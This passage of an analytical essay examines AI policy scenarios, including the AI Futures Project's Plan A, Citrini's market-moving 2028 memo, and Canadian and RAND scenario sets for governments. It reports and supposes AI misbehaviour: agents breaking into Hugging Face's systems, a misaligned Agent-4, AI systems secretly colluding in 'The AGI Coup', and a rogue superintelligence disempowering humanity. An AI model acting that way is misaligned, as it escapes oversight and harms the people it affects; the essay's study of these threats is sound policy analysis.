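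Later chapters mix prediction and recommendation more thoroughly. The American economy grows by about 50 per cent in 2032, which is a prediction. The government starts paying every American adult a dividend, which is a recommendation, and the dividend reaches about $1 million a year by 2035, which is a prediction about the recommended policy. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubted that there is a realistic scenario with such growth that "isn't really science fantasy". A reader who agrees with him could still favour the inspections, but would have to separate them from the economics with little help from the story.

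Séb Krier, an AI policy specialist at an AI company, objected that such scenarios blur description, prediction and recommendation into one story whose detail creates "a false sense of coherence". In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), the team conceded that they wished they had kept these apart better, and said the problem was inherent to the format. They still think other formats are worse, because writers of most AI policy papers can avoid making any real claims about the future.

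### Scenario scrutiny and a liability law

The team writes policy as a story mainly to apply a test it calls scenario scrutiny, described in the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025). The test is to try to write a detailed, plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better. The team thinks many AI proposals fail this test, and that the points where the writer gets stuck show what to fix.

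The writer first has to specify who does what under the policy, and when. She then puts the policy into a world with a definite starting point and works forwards, asking at each step what every company and government would want to do next. If the story needs somebody to act against their own interests, she has found a weakness. A reader objected that this check is useless for a president as erratic as Donald Trump. The AI Futures Project replied that it was only a sanity check, and that a plan may rely on irrational behaviour if its author can argue that it is likely.

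Liability law is a good test case. At a hearing on rogue AI in September 2026, Republican senator Josh Hawley argued for it, saying "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The idea is that a company will take more care to prevent damage by its AI if it must pay for that damage.

Suppose Congress passes such a law in 2026, in the world of *AI 2027*. The law works at first, because customers sue OpenBrain over its clumsy agents' expensive mistakes and the company tests its products better. But in January 2027 OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 in-house. The law may even encourage this, because a model that nobody outside the company can use produces few lawsuits. By September the safety team has signs that Agent-4 is misaligned. OpenBrain's lawyers would rather nobody put this in writing, since a memo could be evidence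 in court. If nobody writes the memo, it can't leak to the *New York Times* as it does in the original scenario.

In October the committee has to choose between slowing down, which could lose OpenBrain its two-month lead over China, and continuing, which risks damages that a court might award years later. The president also wants OpenBrain to stay ahead, so he could promise to protect it from lawsuits. No court would award damages if Agent-4's successors killed almost everyone, because nobody would be left to sue.

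The law fails at the most important decision, but the story suggests how to improve it. Congress could make companies buy insurance before they train a model, so that they pay early. It could also extend the law to models used only inside a company, and protect employees who write down their concerns. Someone arguing for liability in the abstract might never have thought of the memo.

### The same law in other worlds

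The result depends heavily on two of AI 2027's built-in assumptions, a fast takeoff and a close race.

Courts are slow, so the speed of the takeoff matters a great deal. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About two months later, on 29 September, a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI, asking for an order to keep its agents out of other people's computers. In AI 2027, Agent-4 makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so it would make about eight years' worth in the time it took to file that suit. In a five-year takeoff, a court could rule and insurers could raise their prices while the decisions were still open. The Hugging Face case also shows that an AI can harm outsiders before its maker sells it, so there might be more lawsuits in 2027 than the AI 2027 scenario suggests.

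The size of OpenBrain's lead matters because it affects how much a delay for testing would cost. Suppose three months of extra testing would cut the chance of a $100 billion court judgment from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, an expected saving of $8 billion. If a rival is two months behind, the delay could lose OpenBrain the race, at an expected cost of, say, $50 billion, so it skips the tests. If the rival is a year behind, the delay might cost only $5 billion in late sales, so OpenBrain runs the tests. But if OpenBrain also thinks there is only an even chance that a court will rule before superintelligence changes everything, the expected saving falls to $4 billion, and it skips the tests even with a year's lead.

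So the test shows that liability alone is unlikely to restrain a company in a fast, close race, but not that liability is a bad policy. Under the team's definition, the question is whether anyone can write a plausible story in which a policy succeeds, and a story with a five-year takeoff might qualify. Running the policy through one finished scenario is a narrower test, which a policy can fail just because it doesn't suit that scenario.

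Krier made a similar complaint, that it is "not very hard to design a scenario that implicitly favours a particular outcome". The team answered that it is very difficult, because they kept finding that good ideas contradicted other parts of Plan A. Both can be right, because the need for consistency limits a writer mostly after she has chosen her premises.

### What the supplements let a reader change

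Plan A comes with more than a dozen supplements. One, by Lifland, compares it with rival plans, and Hamamoto reports the comparison's main estimates. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D.

| Plan | What happens | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
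| A | Verified slowdown with China | about 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | America sabotages China's AI programme and uses the extra time for safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Domestic regulation without sabotage | about 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company gives up part of its lead | about 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | about 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

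The last column shows the range across five team members, and the takeoff and takeover figures are Lifland's. The team are sympathetic to Plan S, an indefinite halt, and think it might be better than Plan A, but they expect a halt to break down within a decade or so and the race to begin again.

This lets a policy reader vary the policy, which AI 2027 did not offer on this scale, but not the beliefs about how AI develops, which are the same in every row. The disagreements within the team are more useful for seeing how those beliefs matter. Kokotajlo puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover under Plan D at 10 per cent, and Ryan Greenblatt puts it at 55. Under Plan A, everyone on the team puts it between 70 and 81 per cent. Plan A therefore adds at least 60 percentage points for Kokotajlo but at most 26 for Greenblatt. An official who is as hopeful about alignment as Greenblatt has much less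 reason to accept the burdens of a treaty, and she can work this out without understanding the technical arguments.

The team wrote another supplement, on the plan's assumptions, partly to separate its predictions from its recommendations. In *Plan A*, a post published the day after the scenario, Larsen (2026) invited others to write scenarios that vary any part of it. He also said which premises matter. For example, research doesn't have to restart in January 2030, but governments do eventually have to agree on whether they can prevent the theft of model weights.

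It isn't always clear which parts of the plan are essential, which a negotiator would want to know before making concessions. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that research transparency was "in some sense, the foundation of the deal". But when a reader doubted that companies would ever accept it, one of his co-authors replied that it was "NOT a load bearing part of Plan A" and that weaker rules would also work. The two may mean different things, since a deal could survive with less transparency and still be worse at spreading power.

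Plan A's risks also depend on how much computing power speeds up AI research. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, argued that the plan piles up "dry tinder", because the world builds vast numbers of chips during the slowdown and could turn them all to AI research if the deal failed. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that ten times as much computing power might make research three times as fast. Larsen estimates in his post that a tenth as much would make the takeoff six times slower. If the deal collapsed when the world had a hundred times as many chips, a takeoff that would otherwise have lasted a year would take five or six weeks by Kokotajlo's figure, or ten days by Larsen's, if his also holds for increases. The team's answer to Davidson is the fail-safe, and Larsen would also welcome a version of the plan that limits chips more and algorithms less.

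A determined reader can learn from the supplements what to vary and roughly why it matters. But she would have to write the altered story herself to see how it would go, and Larsen pointed out that nobody had published a rival plan as a scenario in nearly as much depth.

### Would China agree, and would America?

Krier called the plan politically naive. He thought the team didn't really know why China would agree, asked what would happen to Taiwan, and doubted that the Chinese state would let the public watch its regulators at work. He also expected the incentives to turn the race into a more dangerous contest between states.

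The team replied that China would agree mainly because its present position is terrible. America is ahead, and Beijing will realise what that means as AI becomes more capable. Alexander adds that China shares American worries about losing control and social disruption, and that an enforced tie is a good result for the side that is losing. The tie wouldn't be quite even, since in the scenario America gets 35 per cent of the world's computing power, China 20 per cent and everyone else 45.

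This is a reasonable argument about China, but it makes the American side harder to believe. If a tie appeals to China because China is losing, it won't appeal to Americans who think they are winning. AI 2040 examines whether Beijing would accept a tie but assumes that Washington would offer one. The team can reply that a recommendation is allowed to assume people follow it, and that the risk of extinction gives America good reason to stop. But most of the political difficulty is in persuading a president that it does, and the scenario begins after somebody has done that.

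Csaba Tóth, a reader who admired the scenario, criticised its politics in a comment below the launch post for *AI 2040*. He thought it assumed that by 2028 politicians would see AI as the AI safety community does, as inseparable from a race with China. He also found it odd that nobody in the story nationalises the companies, which he thought would be popular and legally possible, given that the United States once banned alcohol.

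The team's reply to Krier did not address Taiwan, although Kokotajlo himself told Lawfare that a conflict over Taiwan, for example, could break the deal. The reply was also bad-tempered, and one commenter said it made him think more favourably of Krier. According to Hamamoto, the team later softened its tone and withdrew two of its claims.

Whether inspections could work is a more technical question. The inspectors in the story try to trace every company with more than 0.001 per cent of the world's computing power, or about 2,800 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A hidden 1 per cent would be a thousand times that, or 2.8 million chips, which would be hard to overlook. Alexander estimates that 1.5 per cent could escape inspection, and says the team calculated that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Larsen admits that the team had differing intuitions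 about secret projects and is still very uncertain. Alexander also worries that the deal wouldn't last that long. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and by his count the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

Other groups also want a US-China agreement but present it differently. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, propose a coalition led by the two countries that would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. A lawyer can object to one article of a proposed agreement without deciding whether a scenario's forecast of the economy in 2032 is believable.

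### What officials have taken up

No official appears to have publicly endorsed or rejected Plan A as a whole. Kokotajlo testified at Hawley's hearing but asked for much less. He told senators there was about an even chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He recommended two measures, neither of which needs China's consent: more transparency and, Hamamoto reports, a cut in the share of computing power that leading companies use for AI research, from around half to about 10 per cent. If the team's two estimates hold for a fivefold cut, it would slow research by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

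That was a change from the scenario, in which nothing important happens before the deal with China. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he might regret putting the deal first, because he now thinks it is more likely once America has started to regulate at home. Larsen's post links a similar idea to a critique by Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and in August the team published tentative proposals for domestic rules. The critics may have influenced this change, though the team had already discussed starting at home in one of the supplements. The senators were still split over whether slowing down would give China the lead.

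Some people who may not accept the whole plan have supported parts of it. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, cites their letter and recommends using America's AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. A bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar goes further than Plan A and is closer to Plan S. It would ban superintelligence and send offenders to prison for up to 20 years, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026).

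The Trump administration's offer to China was more modest than Plan A. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in October that the United States would propose a joint warning system for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). Each government would tell the other after an incident, whereas Plan A would require each to let the other's inspectors into its data centres before one happened.

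## The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis: an economic scenario and its readers in the markets

In February 2026 investors read *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (CitriniResearch, 2026), a scenario written as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. In it, American unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38 per cent below its peak of October 2026. The scenario's weakest step was about spending and saving, which any economist could check, whereas few readers of AI 2027 or AI 2040 could check how fast AI research might speed up.

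James van Geelen founded the firm in 2023. On Sunday 22 February, it published the memo with a short preface as an essay titled "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor, supplied the idea. He once worked as an analyst at the hedge fund Citadel, according to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*.

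### From cheap software to doubtful mortgages

In the memo, the trouble starts with software. Coding agents become good enough for companies to threaten to build their own programs, and one buyer uses that threat to get 30 per cent off a renewal. Because ServiceNow charges per user, a customer that cuts 15 per cent of its staff also cancels 15 per cent of its licences. ServiceNow then lays off its own workers and spends the savings on AI.

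Consumers' agents similarly damage companies that profit from people's habits. They compare every delivery service before ordering dinner, which ruins DoorDash's margins. They also avoid card fees by paying in stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the dollar), which hurts American Express.

In the scenario, professionals who lose their jobs take worse ones. A product manager on $180,000 a year ends up earning $45,000 as an Uber driver, and people like her push down the wages of those already doing such work. The top tenth of earners account for more than half of consumer spending, so a 2 per cent fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4 per cent. Companies that sell less buy more AI to protect their margins, and lay off more people. CitriniResearch calls this a loop "with no natural brake".

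The loop then spreads to credit markets. Private credit funds, which lend to companies directly, have financed buyouts of software firms, assuming that customers will keep renewing their subscriptions. Zendesk, a customer-service software company, defaults on a $5 billion loan. Life insurers hold many such loans, so the losses threaten ordinary households' savings, and markets crash in November 2027. By June 2028, investors are asking whether professionals with excellent credit records can keep paying their mortgages, which are part of a $13 trillion market.

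The lending to software firms, at least, is real. *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, put it at over $500 billion at the end of 2025, or 19 per cent of private credit funds' direct loans.

### Where do the savings go?

Economists mostly attacked the memo's step from lost wages to weak spending across the whole economy, and its own example shows why. A company that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its workers have lost $30 million, of which AI suppliers have gained $15 million. The other $15 million goes to the company's owners, or to its customers if it cuts prices.

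If the workers would have spent 90 per cent of the money, and the people who now have it spend or invest only 60 per cent, total spending falls by $9 million. If they also spend or invest 90 per cent, it doesn't fall. The economist Guy Berger asked almost at once on social media what the owners of the agents are doing with their money. EconReporter Plus' *Waller speech; more on tariff* (2026) reproduces his post.

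Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published the best-known rebuttal. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises its argument that the scenario works only if labour income collapses and the owners of capital spend nothing. Otherwise, cheaper production should lower prices and leave people with more to spend. The economist Tyler Cowen asked where the AI companies' revenue would come from if nobody could afford to buy anything.

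This question is harder to answer because, in the memo, technology companies spend $150–200 billion a quarter on data centres throughout the crisis. Their spending is also demand and becomes income for others, although part of it goes to chip makers in Taiwan and Korea.

Two of the critics described conditions under which demand could fall. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, allowed that AI might cause a recession if the losers were so indebted that they cut spending by more than the winners raised it. He saw no evidence of that. Software firms owe a great deal, according to the BIS figure, but this doesn't establish that their cuts would outweigh everyone else's gains. Shearing (2026), in *On that AI "doom loop"*, saw a plausible risk that a few technology firms would collect most of the profits and save them. He expected governments to tax such profits and spend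 the money, since they had acted on a large scale in the pandemic.

Eight days after the essay appeared, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) had formally modelled a version of the loop in *The AI Layoff Trap*. The two economists asked why companies that can see the danger would keep replacing workers. Suppose a worker earns $100 and AI can do the job for $30, so a firm saves $70 by replacing her. In their illustrative figures, she recovers 30 per cent of the lost wage elsewhere and would have spent half of the $70 she doesn't recover on the industry's products. The industry therefore loses $35 in sales. If it has ten equal firms, the one that replaced her loses only $3.50 of those sales, and its rivals lose the other $31.50.

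Each further task is harder to hand over to AI. A firm acting alone keeps automating until fitting AI to the next task costs $66.50, but the ten firms would earn the most in total if each stopped at $35. Every firm knows this and automates too much anyway. In the model, an agreement among the firms to automate less doesn't hold, but a tax on automation can correct the problem.

This gives a good reason to believe the memo's claim that sensible decisions by each company can add up to a bad result for all of them, but it doesn't support the slump the memo describes. The basic model covers a single industry and assumes that owners spend nothing in it, much like the assumption Citadel Securities rejected. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas later relax this assumption and still find that the industry automates more than is good for its profits, but that is a much smaller problem than 10 per cent unemployment.

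### Monday 23 February

The day after publication, the S&P 500 fell 1 per cent to 6,837.75 and the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 1.7 per cent, according to the Associated Press's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026). Some companies in the memo fell much further. American Express fell 7.2 per cent, DoorDash 6.6 per cent and KKR, a private equity firm, 8.9 per cent, according to *Dow tumbles more than 800 points* by CNN's Towfighi.

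Investors had other reasons to sell. On the Friday, the Supreme Court had struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs, and over the weekend he announced a new 15 per cent tariff under a different law. Towfighi also mentions tension with Iran and worries about private credit. IBM fell 13 per cent, its worst day since 2000, after Anthropic published a blog post about using its Claude model to modernise programs written in COBOL, an old programming language.

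Investors were already selling shares in companies that AI might hurt before the essay appeared. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) reported that this selling drove the S&P 500 down 1.6 per cent on 12 February, ten days before the essay came out. The index fell less on 23 February. *Skittish investors spooked as dystopian AI outlooks go viral* (Westbrook, 2026) reported that American software stocks were down more than 20 per cent for the year. According to the BIS, investors began moving away from highly valued American technology companies in late 2025.

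Timing doesn't separate the essay's effect on the market from the new tariff's, since both were public before trading began. Sosnick (2026), in *Mr. Market’s Malign Mood*, noted that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and briefly rose before AI fears took hold, which fits a text spreading over several hours a little better than a presidential announcement. FXStreet's *Citrini’s AI doom report sees software, payment stocks tumble* (2026) reported that the essay had over 22 million views on X.

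The individual share prices are better evidence. A tariff on imports should matter little to DoorDash, an American food delivery app that the memo calls the "poster child" for what agents will destroy. But this evidence is still weaker than it looks, because reporters tend to pick out the named companies that fell furthest. A fair test would compare every company in the memo with similar companies it leaves out, and check whether the memo's winners, such as the chip maker Nvidia, held up better than their peers.

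Commentators disagreed about how much the essay contributed to the selling. DePorre (2026), who writes for traders, called it the primary reason. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *Dow slides nearly 800 points as AI and tariff risks rattle investors* blamed concerns about AI in general. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that a piece of fiction was, perhaps for the first time, partly to blame for a fall in the market. The essay does seem to have been partly to blame. It very likely hurt a few of the companies it named, but its effect on the whole market was at most modest and didn't last. By Tuesday's close the S&P 500 was up 0.7 per cent for the year, according to Briefing.com's *After Hours Report*, so it had regained about three-quarters of Monday's loss.

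### The White House and the Federal Reserve

Pierre Yared, acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, responded to the report within two days, which no official seems to have done for AI 2027. He called the report "science fiction", according to Deep News' *White House Economist Dismisses AI Doomsday Report as "Science Fiction"*. He was answering a question from Bloomberg on 24 February, and the White House doesn't appear to have issued a statement of its own. PYMNTS's *White House Economist Rejects AI Doomsday Fears* quotes him as saying the report "violates some of the basic accounting in economics", because AI will either raise production, income and spending or fail to deliver on its promise.

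That leaves out the case Shearing described, in which AI meets expectations and the people who profit from it save the money. Yared was right that the income must go to someone, but whoever receives it may not spend it.

Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, said the same day that the report overstated the effect on jobs. He called AI a tool that would not replace people (Curran, *Cook says Fed may not be able to counter AI-driven job loss*). Susan Collins and Thomas Barkin, who head the Fed's Boston and Richmond banks, also expected no massive upheaval (Derby, 2026, *Two Fed officials don't see major upheavel from artificial intelligence*). No legislator appears to have joined the discussion.

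Another governor, Lisa Cook, was less reassuring. In a speech that day she warned that AI could raise unemployment while the economy kept growing strongly, and that lower interest rates might then cause inflation instead of creating jobs. Rate cuts also fail in "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", but for nearly the opposite reason. There, spending has collapsed, and cheap credit can't make a company hire a person when an AI costs $200 a month. Cook's scenario doesn't depend on a collapse in demand, so the economists' main objection doesn't apply to it.

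Her colleague Michael Barr had discussed the danger to workers before the essay appeared. On 17 February he gave a speech to business economists in New York, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026), and Fortune (2026) reported his warning that AI might leave many people essentially unemployable. A central bank governor knows far more about the labour market than a small research firm, but his speech got less attention than the essay. The essay had a plot and named companies whose shares investors could sell the next morning.

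### What the label did

The preface describes the essay as "a scenario, not a prediction", and the last paragraphs remind readers that it is still February 2026. Professional readers noticed the disclaimer. DePorre mentioned it in the same paragraph where he blamed the essay for the fall. Lichtenberg (2026), in *People are getting fake news on their phones*, also noted it and warned that the story risked "mutating into fact" as it spread from phone to phone. Two days later, in an article on the Citadel Securities rebuttal, he called the essay's future hypothetical and then wrote that Citrini "predicts a bloodbath" in private credit.

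An investor could take the label seriously and still sell. Suppose she gave the scenario a 2 per cent chance before reading the essay and 5 per cent afterwards. If the index would be 38 per cent lower in that scenario, the extra three percentage points reduce its expected value by about 1.1 per cent, roughly what the S&P 500 lost that Monday. The increase may not be justified, since people tend to find an outcome more likely once someone has told them how it might happen. A trader who thought the essay was nonsense could also have sold if he expected other people to believe it.

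Krugman's comparison with Orson Welles doesn't quite fit. In 1938 Welles broadcast *The War of the Worlds* as if CBS were reporting a Martian invasion, and Krugman recalls that thousands of Americans panicked although the programme occasionally said it was a drama. Those listeners thought the invasion was real, whereas readers of Citrini's memo knew they were reading a scenario set in 2028. The parallel may hold in a way Krugman didn't intend. The media scholars Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow have argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated the 1938 panic, and accounts of the memo's influence may also be exaggerated, since people easily believe that a story had a powerful effect.

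He is more convincing on why the audience was nervous. Americans in 1938 had just been through a second downturn in the Depression and could see war coming, and investors in February 2026 had the tariffs and Iran to worry about.

The memo's format caused a subtler confusion. It presents invented headlines, in capitals and with dates, under the names of Bloomberg, Reuters, the *Financial Times* and Moody's, alongside real facts such as the $10.2 billion buyout of Zendesk in 2022. A reader in February 2026 could tell that a Moody's downgrade dated April 2027 was made up, but it was harder to keep track of which statements were about the present.

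The rebuttal shows that this happens even to careful readers. In one of the memo's headlines, the recruitment website Indeed reports a sharp fall in software vacancies in November and December 2026. Lichtenberg writes that the essay "insists" such jobs are collapsing now, and Citadel Securities answers with real figures from Indeed, which showed vacancies for software engineers up 11 per cent on the year in early 2026. Those figures are good evidence that the slump had not begun, but they don't contradict a story in which it begins nine months later.

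A scenario's dates also become a weaker sign that it is fiction as time passes. The memo includes an invented Bloomberg headline, dated October 2026, about ServiceNow cutting 15 per cent of its workforce. In February the date made clear that the headline was fictional, but a screenshot of it now looks like recent news.

*THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE BOOM* (Bloch, 2026) soon copied the memo's title, date and layout but opened with unemployment at 3.1 per cent, which showed that writing a scenario as if it were a real document adds no evidence for it. Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* describes prediction markets on the original scenario, which count it as having happened if three of five conditions are met before July 2028. The conditions include unemployment above 10 per cent and a fall of more than 30 per cent in the S&P 500. An ordinary financial crisis could produce both,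 so the markets don't test most of what the memo says about AI.

### Who could object, and to what

By Tuesday afternoon, *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'* (Cingari, 2026) was already reporting a backlash from Wall Street economists. They could attack the scenario's premise without access to code or a laboratory because it was one that economists teach to undergraduates. By the end of the week, readers who couldn't judge the premise themselves could find several clear explanations of what was wrong with it.

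The economists said much less about the memo's technical premises. In the memo's scenario, AI agents by 2028 handle research tasks that last many weeks and are smarter than almost all humans at almost everything. Krugman thought Citrini was overhyping AI but said he could be persuaded otherwise. Citadel Securities argued that companies adopt new technology slowly at first, and that replacing office workers on this scale would drive up the price of computing power until people were cheaper again for some tasks. That would slow the replacement, but how much depends on how fast AI becomes more efficient. Macroeconomists are no better placed than officials to know that.

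An official who quickly dismissed the whole essay as science fiction would therefore have rejected too much of it. The argument about demand is a strong reason to doubt the 38 per cent fall in the market, but a much weaker reason to doubt that many professionals will lose their jobs, because total spending can hold up even if wages don't. Lichtenberg reports that Paul Kedrosky, a technology analyst, cited the "Engels' pause", a period in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when British output per person grew while wages stagnated. Cowen, who thought the essay's macroeconomics was wrong from the start, added that he wasn't saying everyone would end up happy.

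## Sets of several scenarios prepared for governments

Unlike AI 2027 and Citrini's memo, reports from government foresight offices usually contain several short scenarios, so that a reader who finds one implausible can turn to another. The offices choose a few large uncertainties, combine their possible outcomes and describe some of the combinations.

In 2023, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the UK's Government Office for Science published an early set of five AI scenarios for 2030. In "AI Disappoints" the technology falls short of expectations, while in "Unpredictable Advanced AI" very capable systems cause serious harm through misuse and accidents. Several more sets have appeared since, and a Canadian one has the fullest public record of how officials and specialists responded to it.

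### A day in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025, a week before AI 2027 came out, about 30 people met in Ottawa to discuss what AI might mean for national security by 2030. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which advises the prime minister and cabinet. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) contains the scenarios and a summary of the discussion.

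They built the scenarios from three questions: how fast AI will improve, whether people can control it, and how many companies or countries will be at the frontier. They allowed five answers to the first question, two to the second and three to the third, which gives 30 combinations. From these they picked five:

- **AI Stall:** AI is barely more capable than in 2026, but it is more reliable and in use almost everywhere.
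- **Precarious Precipice:** AI beats people at many computer tasks but falls short of AGI, and it could leap ahead at any time.
- **Hypercompetition:** two or more companies or states each control a superintelligence.
- **Hyperpower:** a single company or state controls the only superintelligence.
- **Rogue ASI:** nobody controls the superintelligence, which eventually destroys or disempowers humanity.

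Cass-Beggs and da Mota say they preferred extreme scenarios because these are harder to handle and people tend to neglect them. They also dropped every future in which AI has reached human level by 2030 but gone no further. In their view AGI would be "highly transitory", because its owner could run many copies at high speed and would soon have superintelligence. This is the fast takeoff of AI 2027, and none of the five scenarios offers an alternative to it. The security practitioners in Tkeshelashvili's survey expected about five years between AGI and superintelligence, and the set would not help them plan for that period.

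The selection also excluded scenarios in which AI is below human level but uncontrollable, on the grounds that weaker systems are easier to control. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, which suggests that this combination deserved its own scenario. Precarious Precipice mentions agents escaping control, but only as one risk in a world where AI mostly obeys.

### What changed when the country changed

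Participants received the scenarios in a background paper before the workshop, then discussed them in groups. The organisers split the Hyperpower scenario into an American version and a Chinese one. This made a useful comparison because the two versions differed only in who owned the single, controllable superintelligence.

Reactions to the American version were mixed. Some participants thought a superintelligence might solve all the world's problems, and others replied that many problems persist for lack of political will, not ideas. Several thought the main danger was nuclear war, which a rival might start before the gap in power grew too large. Nobody named a benefit of the Chinese version, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Several people said the United States was Canada's ally. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed that, the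 suggestion was "to hope to be on their good side".

A single story with an American company in the lead would not have shown how far the participants' attitudes depended on trusting Washington. The comparison is rough, because the difference may partly reflect who joined each discussion, but it is only possible with a set of scenarios. The same is true of a remark from the closing session that the riskiest scenarios were those with superintelligence in the fewest hands.

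The main recommendation was that governments start preparing now for the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide more specific measures into "no regrets" actions, which would help in most scenarios, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. The first group includes protecting whistleblowers and strengthening computer systems against attack. The second includes emergency "kill switches" for a rogue superintelligence, citizen defence brigades and non-digital backup systems. The last two came up in the discussion of Rogue ASI, so the participants seem to have influenced the advice, though the scenarios still rest on the premises in the background paper.

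Planners would normally carry out the no-regrets actions first and only prepare the bets. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think it may be necessary to carry out both as soon as possible, because AI could advance too suddenly for a government to wait. The worry is reasonable, but carrying out both gives up much of the benefit of comparing scenarios. They recommend removing regulatory obstacles to rapid adoption for AI Stall, and international limits on adoption for Precarious Precipice. These recommendations don't flatly contradict each other, since a government could encourage AI in offices and ban it from missile launches. But a minister who can pass only one bill this year would still have to choose which scenario it should address.

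### RAND's eight futures

In July 2025, RAND announced a larger set of scenarios in a newsletter article, *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) sorted eight futures by how centralised AGI development is and by who gains from it.

| | The US gains | US adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development halts |
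|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several actors race closely** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **One actor leads** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues interviewed 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, who regularly named centralisation as important. Centralisation also suited a report for policymakers because governments can influence it, for example by restricting exports of advanced chips. Pavel and colleagues first showed the interviewees a different set of scenarios, then revised it in response. Many of the experts disliked asking simply whether America would win or lose, so the final version includes outcomes in which neither side gains.

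A discussion of key assumptions follows each short story. The coalition of democracies, for instance, succeeds only if America's allies help keep chips from its rivals and if a technical lead brings geopolitical power. Pavel and colleagues say it is unclear whether the second assumption is true. A diplomat can judge the first assumption better than most AI researchers can, and can find it without searching a technical supplement.

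The choice of axes brings in assumptions that are harder to notice. Because the columns show outcomes rather than causes, an official can't use the table to judge where centralised development is likely to lead. The outcomes are also defined by what happens to the United States and its adversaries. Pavel and colleagues mention another possibility, in which both gain power over the rest of the world, but they fold it into the first two columns, even though it might be the most important outcome for a Canadian or Brazilian official.

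AI systems escape human control in only one of the eight futures, The AGI Coup. In that story the cause is haste, as several companies race to deploy AGI and the cautious ones fall behind. But the scenario is in the row where one actor leads, so a reader could conclude that spreading development among more actors would prevent the loss of control. In the Canadian set, control is a separate question that can be combined with any number of actors, so losing it looks much less like a side effect of monopoly.

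The stories are also short, and the one about war, Mushroom Cloud Computing, is a single paragraph. The AGI Coup depends on AI systems secretly working together, and Pavel and colleagues refer readers to AI 2027 for a more detailed example of how this might happen.

### What all the scenarios in a set share

Comparing scenarios draws attention to the assumptions that differ and away from those they share. All eight of RAND's futures assume that AGI is possible and will transform the world. Pavel and colleagues state this assumption and say that their set isn't comprehensive, but a reader of eight very different scenarios may still feel that she has seen the whole range of possibilities.

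Neither set varies its answers to some of the questions that divide forecasters most. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), identifies three: whether today's methods can reach AGI, how quickly AGI would spread through the economy, and how fast AI would improve after reaching human level (the speed of takeoff). The Canadian scenarios cover the first fairly well, but they leave the speed of adoption to a list of other variables that readers may explore themselves, and they fix the speed of takeoff in advance. Officials can't use either set to compare a fast takeoff with a slow one.

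A set of scenarios can vary only a few of the factors that might shape AI's development, so the writers' judgement about which to vary matters as much as anything in the stories. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios for policymakers. The Centre reports starting with 25 factors, which would give more than 33 million combinations even if each had only two possible values.

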